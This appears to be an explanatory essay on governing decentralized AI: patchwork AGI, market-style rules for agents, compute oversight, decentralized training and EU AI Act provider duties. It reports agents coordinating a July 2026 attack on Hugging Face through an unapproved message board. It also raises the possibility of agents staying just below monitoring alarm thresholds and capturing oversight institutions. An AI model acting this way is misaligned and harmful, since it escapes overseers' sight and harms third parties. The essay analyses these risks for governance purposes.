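A hospital can test a model that sorts chest X-rays into 20 diagnoses on images that doctors have already diagnosed. If the model makes no dangerous mistakes on 3,000 of them, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below 1 in 1,000, provided future patients resemble those in the test. No comparable test exists for an agent that browses the web, writes code and spends money, because nobody can collect a representative sample of what people will ask it to do.

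Drexler saw this as one advantage of AI services with bounded tasks. It comes from the limits on the task rather than the model's size or the number of owners. A frontier company can also sell a narrow service, and a small model with access to a bank account can do a lot of damage.

Having separate systems changes how failures are distributed. Suppose one model serves everyone and has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. Now replace it with 100 independent models, each with the same 1% chance and a hundredth of the users. The expected number of people affected stays the same, but the chance that at least one model fails is

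1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Replacing one large model with 100 smaller ones that each serve 1% of users makes failures more frequent, but each failure affects fewer people. That is usually an improvement, because people can learn from small failures and switch to a model that still works. But if one failing system can cause a catastrophe by itself, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and each model has an independent 1% chance of failing this way, using 100 models instead of one raises the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 63%.

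Spreading AI among many owners may also protect people from domination. Kryś and colleagues say that wider access could help individuals and nations avoid losing economic and political power, and they cite the view that central providers can't be relied on to prevent this loss. However, a hundred hospitals with small models do little to restrain a company with a far more capable one.

### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

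Most safety methods assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will first appear as a single system, which its developer can test before release. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI could instead arise from a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They call this a "patchwork AGI".

They give the example of four agents producing a financial report. One finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse trends. The fourth, an orchestrator, assigns these jobs and combines the results. If none of the four could produce the report alone, testing them one by one wouldn't reveal that the group can. Such tests could miss a group's dangerous abilities in the same way.

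Testing every combination of agents quickly becomes impossible. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and over a million groups of any size. Groups can also cause harm even when no single agent breaks a rule. For example, economists have found that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating, just by watching the market.

A patchwork AGI might also have no clear moment of arrival. Its abilities could jump without anyone training a new model, for instance if someone added an orchestrator that assigned tasks better. People could also be part of it, doing physical or specialised jobs that the agents assign. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily.

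The evidence for this hypothesis is still limited. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams often did worse than a single agent, and Tomašev and colleagues offer no experiments. Their economic argument is stronger. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, and shared communication standards make it easier for agents with different owners to work together. But a patchwork can also consist of large models, so frontier companies face the same problem when they deploy many agents.

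### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose regulating AI agents somewhat like a financial market. Agents would trade services in a controlled environment with four layers of protection. The table lists some of the measures in each layer, along with difficulties the researchers acknowledge.

| Layer | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market rules | Restricted access to outside systems, identities tied to legal owners, automatic pauses | Every useful connection to the outside world could also let harm out |
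| Standards for each agent | Certified resistance to attacks, a reliable way to stop the agent | Safety checks cost time and money, so careless agents may win more business |
| Monitoring | Real-time tracking of risks, trained human overseers, searches for unusually capable groups | Agents may learn to stay just below the level that triggers an alarm |
| Law | Liability for groups of agents, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Tracing harm to the responsible agents is hard |

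The layers work best if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers independently misses a tenth of problems, 1 problem in 10,000 gets past them all. But if a shared weakness, such as reliance on the same false records, makes every layer miss the same 2% of problems, at least 200 in 10,000 get through.

Under one of the market rules, if activity suddenly surged, an automatic "circuit breaker" would first slow down the fastest agents or charge them more, and could eventually halt everything non-essential. Another rule would charge an agent a higher fee for filling a shared database with near-duplicates, because they make searching worse for all the other agents.

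Agents would also put down a deposit before they took on a risky task, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. If a cheat keeps its gains, the deposit deters cheating only when

chance of getting caught × deposit > gain from cheating.

If cheating brings in $10,000 and the overseer catches one case in five, the deposit has to be more than $50,000 to deter it. This rule could push small owners out of the market, because a small clinic may struggle to pay even one such deposit, while a large company can afford many. No realistic deposit would cover the damage from a catastrophe.

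Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate what passes between agents more easily than they can understand a model's internal reasoning. This depends on agents using channels the overseers can see. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unapproved message board to coordinate a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. This shows collective behaviour going wrong, but the agents belonged to one company and weren't small models.

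The proposed market would also need central institutions, such as a directory of agents and a body that can stop them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture these institutions and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They also say that many of the measures still need to be developed. The measures remain a research programme until someone tests them together against capable agents.

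### Why governments watch computing power

Governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) summarises the reasons: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to provide chips, officials can estimate how much computing a training run takes, and a few factories make nearly all the most advanced chips.

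The same paper presents decentralized training as a way around this bottleneck because it would let networks of smaller groups train capable models. If it succeeds, those groups will gain freedom and governments will lose some of their control.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an international agreement to ban training runs above a certain size. Countries would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that undermines the limit, including research on distributed training. This would conflict with joint projects, which depend on some of that research.

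The plan focuses on training because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips.

A limit on training compute also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²³ FLOP after

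ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

At the faster rate, this would take about 1.1 years. A model trained on a modest budget could then have abilities that only very large training runs produce today, so small models won't necessarily stay safe.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". It also discusses the critic Mueller's more sceptical view that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such computing. But as long as frontier training needs enormous amounts of hardware, governments only have to find the largest users.

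### Many sites or many owners

When a large company trains a model across several data centres, the computers still have one owner. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on the governance of computing, say that only about a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing for frontier models, even counting many sites together. Governments could follow these companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing. The sites and the construction work to connect them would still be too big to keep secret.

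Reinforcement learning may weaken this argument, because companies could run it at smaller sites with slower links. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the effect is highly uncertain. But frontier training would still need a huge number of chips, and records of who buys them would remain useful even if the sites became harder to spot.

Open internet runs are harder to oversee because many people own the machines. If participants coordinated directly with each other, as some projects hope, a run could continue after some of them left. Kryś and colleagues warn that it would then be unclear whom to tell to stop it.

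So far, these runs have been too small to undermine oversight of frontier models. Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade, but notes that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on these runs staying far behind. It adds that rules enforced through large data centres can't be applied to models small enough to train without one.

Training runs over the internet could cross legal thresholds long before they reach the frontier. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold that European law uses to identify the most advanced models. If the compute used in the largest internet runs grows fivefold a year, as it did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, one will cross that threshold in early 2028. If it grows twentyfold a year, one will cross it in spring 2027.

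Kryś and colleagues say that government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized AI stays far behind the frontier and people develop good enough defences in the meantime. For example, software companies could use frontier models to fix security flaws before weaker models can find them. But the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only four to six months, and companies train them in ordinary data centres. At present, published weights spread advanced abilities much faster than joint training does.

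### Who is responsible for a joint model?

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the provider. According to the European Commission, the provider is the person, company, public authority or other body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, even for free. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

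When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and contracts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A group of hospitals can therefore assign responsibility in its founding agreement. If Pluralis placed Pluralis-8B on the European market, the company would probably be the provider, and the hundreds of people who lent machines probably wouldn't be. If a network had no company or legal body behind it, officials might not know whom to contact, because hosting a model in a public repository doesn't make the repository its provider.

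Those who adapt an existing model usually don't become its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the larger Apertus model, that is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training it on another billion tokens of hospital text would take

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or 5,000 times less. This spares small developers a lot of work. A hundred hospitals could each adapt the model without any of them becoming responsible for it as a provider. Whoever combines general-purpose models into a product does have duties for the resulting system, however, so the operator of an orchestrator may be the best party to hold responsible for how the models behave together.

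The Act has lighter documentation rules for open-source models, but only if people can freely use, change and share them and the weights are public. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, charging for hosted access can also end open-source status. A network like the one Pluralis plans would not qualify, because it would sell access to a model whose weights nobody can extract.

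Article 92 of the Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, with help from independent experts and access to its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to impose fines. How much these powers achieve depends on who holds the weights:

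| Arrangement | Likely provider | Who can correct the model | What withdrawal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model from one company | The company | The company, for all users at once | End authorised use |
| Open-weight model | The organisation that released it | Anyone, but only in their own copy | Stop official downloads, while existing copies remain |
| Consortium that keeps its weights private | The coordinator or the consortium | The members together | End use if all members comply |
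| Permissionless network whose participants hold full copies | Unclear if no legal body runs it | Whoever can get participants to adopt a new version | Little, unless participants cooperate |
| Separate models under an orchestrator | Each model's developer, with the operator responsible for the system | Each owner, for its own model | Remove one model while the others keep working |

The last arrangement has the advantage that an operator can replace one faulty model without shutting down the whole service. Much of this is based on guidelines that aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

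### Concentrated power or dispersed danger

Limiting the most capable models to a few developers makes misuse easier to prevent, but it also gives those developers more power. They could misuse that power, cut off people who depend on their models, or gain so large an advantage that nobody could challenge them. Governments that monitor all large-scale computing would gain power too. People who worry about these outcomes have good reason to want capable models that no single company or state controls.

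The main argument against dispersal is that it may be impossible to undo. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A country that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might still be unable to prove to its rivals that it had done so. He rates the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse, but the political influence of AI companies as reversible. The second rating seems too optimistic if a company gets far enough ahead, since a government may no longer be able to overrule it.

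Which danger is greater depends on what a model can do. Restricting the X-ray model would deprive hospitals of a useful tool and prevent little harm. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, each additional holder would add to the risk, because any one of them could cause a disaster. Dispersal therefore works best for models that can't do catastrophic harm, but those models also do the least to limit the power of a frontier company. To counterbalance that company, other groups would need models nearly as capable as its own, which would be the most dangerous ones to copy widely.

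Several owners could share control of a powerful model without each having a copy. When Kryś and colleagues sorted training runs by the number of parties and locations, they found no example of several parties putting their computers in one place. A consortium that did this could train its model in a data centre that governments can monitor, and its members could decide together how to use the model. They would have to keep the weights private and settle disputes through a common governing body. People outside the consortium would have no more control over it than over a company's model.
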